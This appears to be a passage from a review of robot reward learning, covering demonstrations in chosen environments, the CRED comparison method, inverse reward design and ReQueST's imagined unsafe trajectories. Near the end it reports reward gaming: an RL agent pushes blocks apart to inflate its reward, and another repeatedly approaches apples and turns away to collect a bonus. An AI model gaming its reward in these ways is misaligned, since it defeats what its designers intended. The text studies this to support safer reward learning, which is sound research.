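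Fixed features help here as well. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two experts were not enough to determine the reward. Once the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to determine it exactly.

### Choosing environments by the cost of being wrong

Ruling out as many rewards as possible can waste demonstrations on differences that would never affect what the robot does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the environment in which the robot's current belief would serve it worst. For each environment $T$, they find the behaviour $\pi$ that is best on average over the candidate rewards, then measure how far it falls short of the best behaviour under each candidate:

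$$\max_{T}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

With three equally likely weights and an owner who never errs, the delivery robot's two unusual streets tied on information gain, but this rule separates them. In the 7-minute street, the robot's best guess is to cross the grass, which would lose three points if $w = 0.2$ and nothing otherwise, or one point on average. In the 9-minute street, its best guess is the pavement, which would lose one point if $w = 0$ and nothing otherwise, or a third of a point on average. In the ordinary street, the robot loses nothing, because the pavement is right under every weight. Under this rule, the robot therefore asks for a demonstration in the 7-minute street. If the expected loss is zero in every available environment, the robot has no reason to ask for another demonstration.

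In one test, a simulated expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. The learner could place obstacles and saw two walks in each maze. After three mazes chosen by this rule, it had located all three goals and all the lava. It found only the nearest goal when it used a single maze. The learner also failed when obstacles were placed at random, partly because some of those mazes left the expert unable to reach any goal. The rule tends to avoid impossible mazes, since being wrong about the reward makes no difference where all behaviour is equally good.

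The researchers then used a simpler version of the rule for harder simulated tasks. They changed the walls of a larger maze, and the gravity and body parts of three simulated robots. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations, and the table shows how well it performed in environments where it had seen no demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Reward learned in one environment | Reward learned in random environments | Reward learned in chosen environments | Copying the expert's actions |
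|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger maze | 52 | 53 | 71 | 22 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 16 | 40 | 35 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 | 130 |

Learning a reward from several environments usually worked better than learning it from one. In the larger maze, extra demonstrations in a single environment made no significant difference. The evidence for choosing the environments carefully is weaker, since careful choice scored higher than random choice in two tasks and slightly lower in the other two, with standard errors of up to 13 points. In Swimmer, copying the expert worked so well that learning a reward was unnecessary.

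Choosing five environments also took half a day to a full day of computing, depending on the robot. An owner could not be expected to wait that long between demonstrations, but a manufacturer could prepare a set of environments in advance.

### People who know they are teaching

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator just does the task, but a person who knows that a robot is learning can deliberately choose a more informative route. In the ordinary street, an owner who doesn't mind the robot crossing grass would normally take the pavement, which reveals nothing. The owner could instead walk across the grass, even though it takes two minutes longer. Under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, this walk raises the robot's belief in $w = 0$ from a third to 0.80. Crossing the grass in the 7-minute street would have raised it only to 0.52.

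Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really teach like this. They model a teacher who chooses a trajectory $\xi$ according to what an observer would conclude from it:

$$P(\text{teacher shows } \xi) \propto b(\xi)^{\alpha}$$

Here $b(\xi)$ is the probability that an observer using Bayes' rule assigns to the true reward after seeing $\xi$. A larger $\alpha$ makes the teacher more likely to pick the most revealing trajectory.

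In the main experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. The researchers asked half the participants to do the task and the other half to show it to a partner who would later face a different grid. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm, which had no information about anyone's intention to teach, learned the true reward better from the people who were showing the task.

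The game was well suited to teaching because people could loop without losing points, whereas a detour with a full cup of coffee takes time and may spill it. Ho and colleagues also prevented the algorithm from giving any tile except the goal a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have given the purple tiles a positive reward because people looped over them.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat teaching as part of a game in which the human and the robot share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. They prove that the human's best strategy is not to act as they would alone. According to *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human has an incentive to be informative because the robot then becomes more helpful. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative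 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), waiting would waste time if the person were cooking alone, but it is sometimes the best choice with the robot because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead it about the recipe.

Demonstrations in ordinary places can teach a robot something, but they have limits. An owner who hates having the grass crossed can't show it on an ordinary street, where everyone takes the pavement. A robot programmed to treat the owner's route as a lesson could infer that an owner who didn't mind would have crossed the grass, but it would then misjudge any owner who was just in a hurry.

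Teachers also have to know what the robot is missing. In the coffee study, people who watched the robot often misidentified its mistake, and people told to focus on the laptop disagreed about what to show. As Amin and colleagues point out, cooperative IRL considers only one environment, so ambiguity that only another environment could remove remains.

### Acting well in an unfamiliar place

An unusual environment helps only if the person still behaves nearly optimally in it. Suppose someone in a rebuilt maze can reach y in four steps and x in five, but overlooks a gap in the wall and thinks x is 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, choosing y is sensible given that belief if y is worth 30% of x. But a learner that assumes the person saw the gap will infer that y is worth at least 80% of x. Under Ng and Russell's inequalities, this permanently rules out the true reward. The noisily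 rational model only lowers its probability, but repeated oversights of the same kind would have much the same effect.

The experiments with chosen environments avoided this problem by using simulated experts. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a new expert for each altered maze or robot body, so every demonstration came from an expert trained in that setting. Ho and colleagues' participants were people, but they too had practised with the tiles before they taught. In the driving-style study, by contrast, at least one person had to stop at a junction after misjudging an unfamiliar brake.

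Practice would make demonstrations in unusual environments more reliable, but it takes up the owner's time, which the robot is meant to save. Moving a laptop to the other side of the table probably requires no practice, while driving on ice might require days. With a comparison, the person doesn't have to find the gap in the wall, because the robot can show both routes. But someone who judges a route against the best possible one still has to notice the gap.

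## Delivery routes and cluttered tables: choosing where to ask

A robot that asks for comparisons can rebuild the maze too, and because it plans both routes itself, nobody has to practise in the new maze first. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced CRED, a method that works this way. CRED generates an environment, plans how the robot should behave there for two hypothetical owners with different preferences, and asks the real owner which behaviour is better. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, tested a later version on harder tasks and with 25 people.

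### A search inside a search

CRED runs two searches before each question. The inner one takes the place as given and looks for the best pair of trajectories to show:

1. Draw many weight vectors from the robot's current belief, and keep a few that point in very different directions.
2. For each of these, plan the trajectory that would be best if those were the owner's true weights.
3. Calculate the information gain for every pair of planned trajectories, and keep the pair with the highest.

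On the delivery robot's ordinary street, all three plans would be the pavement route, leaving nothing to compare. The outer search therefore changes the place. If $\theta$ stands for the settings of the place and $F$ for the information gain, the whole problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\ F(\xi_A, \xi_B;\theta)$$

Scoring a place is slow because the robot has to plan several trajectories in it. CRED therefore uses *Bayesian optimisation*, a way of finding the highest point of an unknown function in few tries. It uses the places scored so far to predict a score $\mu(\theta)$ for every other place, with uncertainty $\sigma(\theta)$. It then scores the place where $\mu(\theta) + \kappa\,\sigma(\theta)$ is highest. A larger $\kappa$ makes it choose places whose predicted scores are uncertain more often.

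### One question, from belief to answer

Suppose the delivery robot starts with its three weights equally likely, and its owner sometimes errs ($\beta = 1$). The pavement takes 10 minutes, and the short cut, which is 100 metres long, takes 7. The robot can imagine any part of the short cut as grass and the rest as paved.

| Grass on the short cut | Who would take the short cut | Information gain |
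|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Everyone | 0 bits |
| 30 m | Owners with $w = 0$ or $0.05$ | 0.56 bits |
| 60 m | Owners with $w = 0$; those with $0.05$ don't mind which | 0.57 bits |
| 100 m | Owners with $w = 0$ | 0.67 bits |

After the outer search scores the first three versions, there is little reason to look between 30 and 60 metres. Its predictions are less certain at the far end, so it may try 100 metres next and find the best street of the four.

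The robot then shows its owner the two routes on that street. If the owner picks the short cut, the probability of $w = 0$ rises from 0.33 to 0.89. If the owner picks the pavement, $w = 0$ becomes very unlikely, but the other two weights remain almost equally likely. Asking about the same street again would then give only 0.15 bits of information, whereas asking about a street with 40 metres of grass would give 0.52. The best place to ask depends on the answers so far, so CRED searches again before every question.

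A robot that plans every trajectory for some possible owner can't ask about the 14-minute detour on the street as it is. If the robot can also imagine changes to the street, it can ask about the detour, because an owner who hates grass would take it if the 10-minute pavement were closed.

### Wind, objects and road surfaces

The 2026 version has three simulated tasks. In each, 10 simulated users with very different weights answered the questions.

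| Task | What the robot can change | What the user may care about | Final correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | Strength of the wind | Side of approach, speed of descent | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee across a table | Positions of the objects | Objects the arm passes over, length of the movement | 0.979 |
| Delivering food through a street network | Surfaces of the streets on the shortest path | Surfaces crossed, length of the route | 0.906 |

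The table holds seven kinds of object on a grid of 16 squares, so describing a layout takes 112 yes-or-no settings. Bayesian optimisation works poorly with that many, so the researchers trained a neural network to describe each layout with 20 numbers and searched over those instead.

CRED passed a correlation of 0.95 within four questions in the landing task and within ten in the table task. The landing task has only two features, so the robot only has to find one angle, the direction in which the weights point. Four faultless answers could halve the circle four times and leave an arc of 22.5 degrees, and guessing the middle of that arc gives a correlation of at least 0.98 if both features vary equally. On street surfaces, which involve more weights, the correlation reached 0.906 after about 16 questions.

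Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two other ways of generating questions. One picks the most informative pair from trajectories in which the robot moved at random. The other generates trajectories by following the robot's current best guess at the reward, with a quarter of the actions random. The best-guess method levelled off at a correlation of about 0.6 and produced no informative questions after about the first eight. Both trajectories in each question follow the same guess, so they seldom differ in a way that would test it.

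When the researchers removed either of CRED's two searches, it learned more slowly or ended less accurate in all three tasks. In the 2025 preprint, the robot learned in one grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the researchers tested the learned reward in three other grids. Behaviour based on CRED's reward fell 0.7% short of the best possible on average. With only the inner search it fell 4.5% short, with only the outer search 4.8%, and with random trajectories in the original grid 4.4%. Neither search alone did better than random trajectories, but the two together did much better. This makes sense because the robot learns little from a comparison if both trajectories serve the same guess about the reward, even on an informative street, or if two different guesses lead to the same route.

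The preprint's second test was closer to real deliveries. The robot learned on a small made-up network with nine junctions, then planned routes on a real street map. Random trajectories led to a shortfall of only 0.33% on that map, which left very little room for improvement. CRED's shortfall was 0.01%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Chosen places against random ones

An engineer could skip the outer search and ask about places drawn at random. In the 2026 version, the researchers tested this by keeping CRED's inner search and drawing as many random places as Bayesian optimisation tried. The robot learned less well than with full CRED in all three tasks. This is the cleanest evidence in these experiments for choosing carefully where to ask for a comparison. It is a little stronger than the evidence for demonstrations, where chosen mazes and robot bodies beat random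 ones in only two of four tasks.

The one exception was the street network, where random trajectories in random places did no worse than CRED. Tung and colleagues note that these trajectories don't have to reach the customer. A wandering robot can cross a lot of grass and no asphalt, or the reverse, so it produces more varied combinations of features than any sensible delivery would. They argue that people, unlike simulated users, find such trajectories hard to interpret.

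### Twenty-five people, six questions a task

To test whether real people could use the method, the researchers recruited 25 people on their university campus. For each of three methods, each person answered six questions on the coffee task and six on the street task, looking at arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. The numbers below are medians, and the last two rows cover both tasks together.

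| | CRED | Random trajectories, random places | Best guess, one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in every comparison but one, its accuracy against random trajectories in the table task. This is surprising because the gap, 0.97 against 0.75, is one of the larger ones. The researchers mention a few outliers, who may not have followed the instructions. Their test ranks the differences between methods by size, so about four of the 25 people with large differences in favour of random trajectories would be enough to make the result non-significant. Their project page, *CRED* (2026), reports that CRED significantly outperformed both alternatives and omits the exception.

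The study supports CRED as a whole but doesn't show which part of it helped. The second method differs from CRED both in how it makes trajectories and in how it picks places, and the third stays in one place. No participant answered questions that combined CRED's planned trajectories with random places, the combination that isolated the value of choosing places in the simulations. For real people, the benefit could come entirely from seeing two sensible routes instead of two aimless ones.

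The workload ratings also cover only different kinds of comparison, because no participant gave a demonstration. They show that some questions are easier to answer than others, but not whether answering questions is easier than demonstrating a route. Demonstrations would have been simple to include, since participants were already looking at a map with arrows on it and could have drawn the route they wanted. Both of CRED's trajectories are routes that some owner would choose, so a drawn route in the same imagined streets might well have taught the robot as much as a comparison did.

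### Scoring people against the researchers' numbers

The correlations depend on the preferences the researchers asked participants to adopt. They told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that routes across grass might use more energy. These instructions were based on exact weights. For the streets, the penalties were 1 for each unit of distance, plus 5 on asphalt, 2 on grass and 0.1 on other surfaces. A metre of asphalt carries a total penalty of 6 and a metre of grass 3, so the weights favour accepting up to two metres of grass to avoid one of asphalt. A participant who would accept three followed the instructions at least as faithfully but scored lower.

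The measure itself is also forgiving in places. It correlates the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. If the grid holds every combination of values, and feature $i$ has spread $\sigma_i$, the correlation between true weights $w$ and learned weights $\hat w$ works out as

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, w_i\, \hat w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 w_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \hat w_i^2}}$$

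With equal spreads, a reward that penalised only asphalt would reach a correlation of 0.91 in the street task, well above the median of 0.78 that people reached with CRED. Yet a robot using this reward would take a detour of any length to avoid a metre of asphalt. The real spreads would change the 0.91 figure, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee good routes.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove more generally that even when the learned weights point in almost the right direction, there is no limit to how much reward the resulting behaviour can lose. In their three planning problems, the average correlation between the closeness of the weights and the reward collected was only 0.41 to 0.45. The preprint's test in unfamiliar grids is therefore more valuable than the near-perfect correlations, because the test measured behaviour.

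CRED also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and imagining new streets cannot make up for a missing feature. The searches take a lot of computation too. If the outer search tries 20 places and the inner search plans for ten weight vectors in each, one question requires 200 plans. That is manageable on a small street map, but in the landing task each plan requires training a policy by reinforcement learning.

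### Answers about places that do not exist

People may not judge an imagined street as they would judge their own. Economists have studied a related problem for decades because they often estimate what people value by asking them to choose between invented products or journeys. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews evidence that these choices can differ from the ones people make when they have to pay. People tend to overstate how much they value things when nothing is at stake.

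An owner comparing two routes on a screen doesn't experience the delay. Someone who would in practice accept a half-minute delay to spare ten metres of grass might accept two minutes when choosing on a screen. CRED would learn this stated preference quickly and accurately, and the robot would then deliver later than the owner actually wants. The 25-person study could not have detected this problem, because participants were reporting the researchers' preferences rather than their own.

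Economists use invented choices anyway because data from real markets have limitations. According to the second part of the same review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), these data leave it unclear which options people considered and what the rejected ones were like, and the options vary too little to reveal what matters. A robot watching its owner on an ordinary street faces the same problems.

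An imaginary place need not be strange, and people in the study found CRED's questions easier than questions set in a single fixed place. Random trajectories in random places were the hardest to judge, which suggests that aimless behaviour confuses people more than an unfamiliar layout does. But easy questions can still get misleading answers if an owner's priorities differ between a quiet lane and a busy road, as passengers' did between driving tasks. Answers about an imagined road would then teach the robot what the owner wants on that road, which may not be what they want elsewhere. The preprint's stated assumption is that the true reward stays the same everywhere.

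That assumption is hard to check on ordinary streets, because every candidate weight predicts that the owner will choose the pavement there. A useful test needs a real street where the candidates predict different choices. If there were many of those nearby, the robot could have asked about them instead of invented ones, but even one or two would be worth using for the check. A designer can also limit what the robot may invent, as Tung and colleagues did in the street task by keeping the layout and changing only the surfaces along the shortest path.

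### Knowledge the robot may never use

If a robot never leaves the ordinary street, an error in its learned reward for crossing grass does no harm, so it doesn't need to ask about grass. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a method that asks only what the robot needs to know to behave well in its current environment.

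In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four foods, but walls and a four-step limit leave only two sensible paths. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas one trying to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

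To find such questions, the robot first draws several reward functions from its belief and works out the best behaviour for each, much as CRED's inner search does. Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be its belief about the total reward that behaviour $\pi$ would collect. It picks the two behaviours whose difference in reward is most uncertain,

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\,\pi'}\ H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi')\big)$$

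and then asks the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference. The cherry adds the same amount to both totals and drops out of the subtraction. For the delivery robot, a gravel drive that every route has to cross would drop out in the same way, and the robot would never ask about gravel. CRED, by contrast, might invent a street to find out.

The robot can ask for a rating of a single food or a comparison of two short clips instead of asking about the two behaviours directly, provided that the answer helps to estimate the difference in how good they are. The method does not need to find the better behaviour when the two are almost equally good, since a small difference leaves little to be uncertain about.

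In tests with simulated answers, the savings were large where much of the environment was irrelevant. Two simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, learning from 20 ratings of short clips. The swimming robot's behaviour fell 2.4 points short of the best with this method and 11.8 points short with the strongest alternative method. For a four-legged robot, the shortfalls were 2.2 and 15 points. However, the method did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward overall. Its questions were about the stretch of corridor the robot was about to use, while the alternatives spread theirs along the whole length.

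Elsewhere the method's advantage was smaller. In the driving simulation of Sadigh and colleagues, the method was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On standard walking and running tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks. It also took about 40 hours of computing for a corridor task that took the alternatives two or three hours.

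### Asking in one place for use in another

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method built for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward that works in others. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) falls between their approach and CRED's. The designer names the places where the robot will work, and the robot learns the reward only as precisely as it needs to for those places, even if it has to ask its questions elsewhere.

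The designer also supplies a score $f$ for how well two rewards agree about behaviour in those places, such as whether they rank the same routes in the same order. The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it can't measure agreement with it directly. Instead, it looks for the question $Q$ after which the rewards it still considers likely would agree best with one another:

$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\ \mathbb{E}_{w,\,w' \mid \text{answer}}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

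Suppose the delivery robot will work only on the street with the 9-minute short cut, and its owner never errs. A question about that street and one about the 7-minute street have the same information gain. But weights of 0.05 and 0.2 both mean taking the pavement on the 9-minute street, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart. After a question about the 9-minute street, all the remaining candidate weights give the same route there. After one about the 7-minute street, two candidates drawn at random give the same route only two thirds of the time on average, because an answer of "grass" leaves both 0 and 0.05 possible, and these lead to different routes on the 9-minute street.

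In one of their simulated experiments, the robot had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon. It asked questions about one model of robot arm, and the researchers scored the learned reward on a different model. All three versions of $f$ that they tried beat ordinary information gain. The answers were again simulated, so the experiment does not test whether a patient would judge the two arms the same way.

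Nobody has combined this score with CRED's search for places, although Tung and colleagues note that their framework can accommodate other objectives. The combination would let a robot invent any street that helps it learn, while ignoring any difference the answer would make only on streets it will never see.

### How much of the reward to learn

Lindner's doctoral dissertation, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), argues that the goal is good behaviour rather than a good approximation of the true reward. That is right for a feeding arm that stays at one table, where learning more than it needs to behave well would waste its owner's time.

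It is less helpful for a delivery robot that gets new streets every week. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) explains that the closeness of the learned weights means the same thing in every environment, while the reward collected describes only the scenarios tested. The more the robot's surroundings will change, the more useful it is to learn weights that currently make no difference, as CRED tries to do. If the designer can list the likely streets in advance, the method of Ellis and colleagues fits better than either extreme.

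A robot that skips a question can sometimes ask it later. When the food-collecting robot moves to a grid where the pear is within reach, it still has a record of its uncertainty about pears, and one more rating resolves it. Postponing the question does no harm if the owner is available when the surroundings change and the robot checks its uncertainty before acting. But a delivery robot that meets its first gravel path at night, when nobody is awake to answer, would have done better to ask about an imagined one beforehand.

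## Dangerous and failed behaviour: asking about what a robot should not do

Misjudging a gravel path at night only makes a delivery robot late, but it has to learn about the danger of hitting cyclists before it meets one, because a mistake could injure somebody. Demonstrations are a poor way to teach this because competent people avoid crashes.

Suppose a driver can either brake, for a reward of 0, or crash, for a reward of −10. Under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, this driver crashes about once in 22,000 choices. If a crash scored −1,000 instead, the driver would practically never crash. If a robot starts out treating the two values as equally likely and then watches 1,000 safe choices, it will give −1,000 a probability of only 51%.

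The size of the crash penalty matters once the robot has to weigh risks. With rewards measured in minutes, avoiding a 1% chance of a crash is worth a delay of 0.1 minutes if a crash scores −10, and ten minutes if it scores −1,000. Asking the owner to choose between a crash and a 100-minute delay would distinguish these cases, because the owner would choose the crash only in the first case. But someone has to think of asking about crashes, and the robot needs a way to show one without causing it.

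### Lava on the way to the target

Designers who write a reward by hand can also overlook a danger. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She considers only dirt and grass when she tests her reward, and the robot behaves well. When the robot later encounters lava, it takes the short way through and burns, because her reward has no penalty for lava.

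They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. Suppose she wrote weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$ when the weights she really wanted were $w^*$. They model her choice as

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^* \cdot \Phi(\xi)\big]\Big)$$

where the average is over the trajectories $\xi$ that the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$. In words, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the places they have in mind. Bayes' rule then turns the weights Alice wrote into a belief about the weights she wanted. Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that lava is safe.

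In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under $\tilde w$, then runs IRL as if people had demonstrated that behaviour. Writing a reward therefore leaves much the same gap in what the robot knows as demonstrating in ordinary places.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the way round takes 12 steps and the way across takes six, each step subtracts one point, and the lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely. The lava's average value is 0, so crossing scores −6 on average and going round scores −12, and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst reward it considers possible. Crossing then scores −16 and going round still scores −12, so the robot goes round.

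When a robot plans for the worst case, its choice depends on what it measures rewards against. If it scored both routes relative to the crossing, the crossing would be worth 0 and going round would be worth −16 at worst, so the robot would cross. The researchers got the best results by measuring against the average features of behaviour in the training environment. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that its owner would have liked. If the lava had been gold worth +10, going round would have scored 16 points less than crossing.

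In simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when it had no feature for lava and worked from raw sensor readings. The method worked less well when the written reward scored terrain only after a classifier had sorted it into the familiar types. In that case, the robot had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched the resulting behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it. Programs supplied the written rewards, so these experiments don't test the method on the mistakes that real engineers make.

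Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to further progress, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. But the robot has to ask about lava before it reaches any.

### Asking about imagined trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let a robot ask about dangers it has only imagined. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

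1. The robot records what happens as it moves around, without any feedback from a person, and trains a model that predicts the result of each action.
2. It uses the model to generate imagined trajectories. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.
3. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the robot uses the model and the learned reward to plan what it really does.

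To generate a question, the robot searches for the trajectory $\xi$ that maximises

$$J(\xi) + \lambda \log p(\xi)$$

Here $p(\xi)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps the questions more realistic. The robot uses four criteria for $J$ in turn. The last column describes what each criterion produced in a car-racing game.

| The robot looks for | Purpose | In the racing game |
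|---|---|---|
| The most disagreement among its networks | Get labels that are likely to change the reward | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | Catch bad behaviour that the networks score highly | The car follows the road round a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of danger, which are rare otherwise | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
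| The greatest difference from trajectories already labelled | Cover more kinds of behaviour, especially early on | The car stands still |

People label states in this method. Reddy and colleagues mention that people could compare the imagined trajectories instead, but they didn't test this. A label marks a state as unsafe without indicating how bad it is, so the designer has to choose the number. The researchers set good states to +1 and unsafe ones to −10 in a navigation task, and to +10 and −1 in the racing game. A state that is 90% likely to be good and 10% likely to be unsafe then scores −0.1 in the navigation task and 8.9 in the game. Someone who labels both a scratched bumper and an injured cyclist "unsafe" can't tell the robot that the injury is far worse, but could do so by comparing them.

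### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognising handwritten digits, the navigation task and the racing game. Programs with access to the true reward supplied all the labels. For the digits, ordinary training examples covered only 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, although the model that generated the imagined digits was trained on all ten.

In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the test. Some methods gathered trajectories by having the agent act in the training environment, where it rarely went near the trap. In the test, these agents never completed the task, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

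The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, so the networks gave the highest scores to the corner beyond it. The Feeding robot had made the same kind of error when it carried the spoon past the mouth. ReQueST found the corner by searching for high predicted rewards, and the simulated user labelled it neutral. That label corrected the networks' error before any agent acted on it.

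The navigation result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the model of movement themselves and let the robot imagine jumping to any point in a single step. It could therefore ask about the trap without learning how to get there. They intended the task partly as a sanity check. When the navigation agent and the digit classifier faced the same situations in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes did worse. Imagined trajectories helped most when the robot would next face situations missing from its ordinary experience.

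The racing game was a harder test because the robot had to learn a model that generated images. ReQueST beat both the methods that relied on real trajectories and a version whose queries used random imagined ones. Removing the search for low predicted rewards hurt performance most, because the car seldom left the road without it. Realism also mattered more in this game, because unrestricted imagined trajectories became too strange to interpret. The researchers therefore started each one from a real scene and kept it plausible under the model.

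### Apples near a cliff edge

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent has to eat three apples in a simulated 3D arena, which it sees from its own viewpoint. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent must not fall off the edge. In another, it must not touch two red blocks. The distance between the blocks sets the agent's reward, so moving them amounts to reward tampering.

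Twenty contractors, told to avoid the dangers, spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the program could learn a model from their recordings. Scoring the imagined clips took ten more hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. They scored 500 clips of random movement, then 200 that the program had generated to have very high or very low predicted rewards.

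About 94% of the human time therefore went to exploration rather than feedback. That could be reasonable for a manufacturer that uses one model for many tasks, but an owner is unlikely to spend 160 hours guiding a robot around a kitchen.

In the arena without walls, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' slips while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The ordinary agent, which had access to the true reward, ate all three, and an agent that moved at random ate one. In the version with red blocks, the ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart to increase its reward, and only the ReQueST agents succeeded at the task.

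The remaining failures came mostly from the learned model. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long imagined trajectories sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The researchers had also written a bonus for eating apples, which the program gave whenever the predicted reward rose high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes earned it by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Planning 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes on 50 computers.

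### A model that has never seen the danger

A model trained only on safe behaviour may depict unsafe behaviour wrongly. If every recording shows a coffee mug upright, the model has no example of what happens when the mug tips. It might generate a picture of the mug on its side with the coffee still inside. A person who labels that picture "neutral" has judged it correctly, but the robot will learn that tipping the mug is harmless.

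Blurred pictures can lead to the same mistake. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to score a clip 0 if it was too blurry to make out, the same score as a view with no apples. If the model blurs a danger it has rarely seen, the robot will learn to treat the danger as neutral.

In the arena, the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall or a touched block and repeated the whole process, including the scoring. The finished agents were about as safe as before. Contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge, so they didn't need to see it fall.

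That only works if the robot passes through a recognisable warning zone before the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest letting the robot drop plastic cups instead, in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain. They also note that people could in principle check the finished agent by watching it in the learned model, but their model did not stay coherent for a whole episode.

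### Reward models that approve of failures

Recordings of real failures would help with such mistakes, but most robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Data collectors often discard failures because robots that learn by copying need good examples. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that the shortage of failure data makes current robot reward models assign rewards that are too high.

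These models take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and score how well the robot is doing. The researchers tested three:

- ReWiND, which they trained on a large collection of expert demonstrations, plus artificial failures made by altering successful recordings
- GVL, which gives a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, the video frames in shuffled order and asks for a score for each
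- Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model with further training in judging progress, which receives three camera views and a picture of the finished task

The videos came from RoboArena, a project whose evaluators, at several sites, run robots on tasks they choose and score each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues used 723 tasks with two to six runs each. For every pair of runs with different human scores, they checked whether each model ranked the two as the evaluator had.

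The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. Guessing would achieve 50%. If the errors were random, 77% agreement would provide 0.22 bits per comparison, and 62% agreement would provide 0.04.

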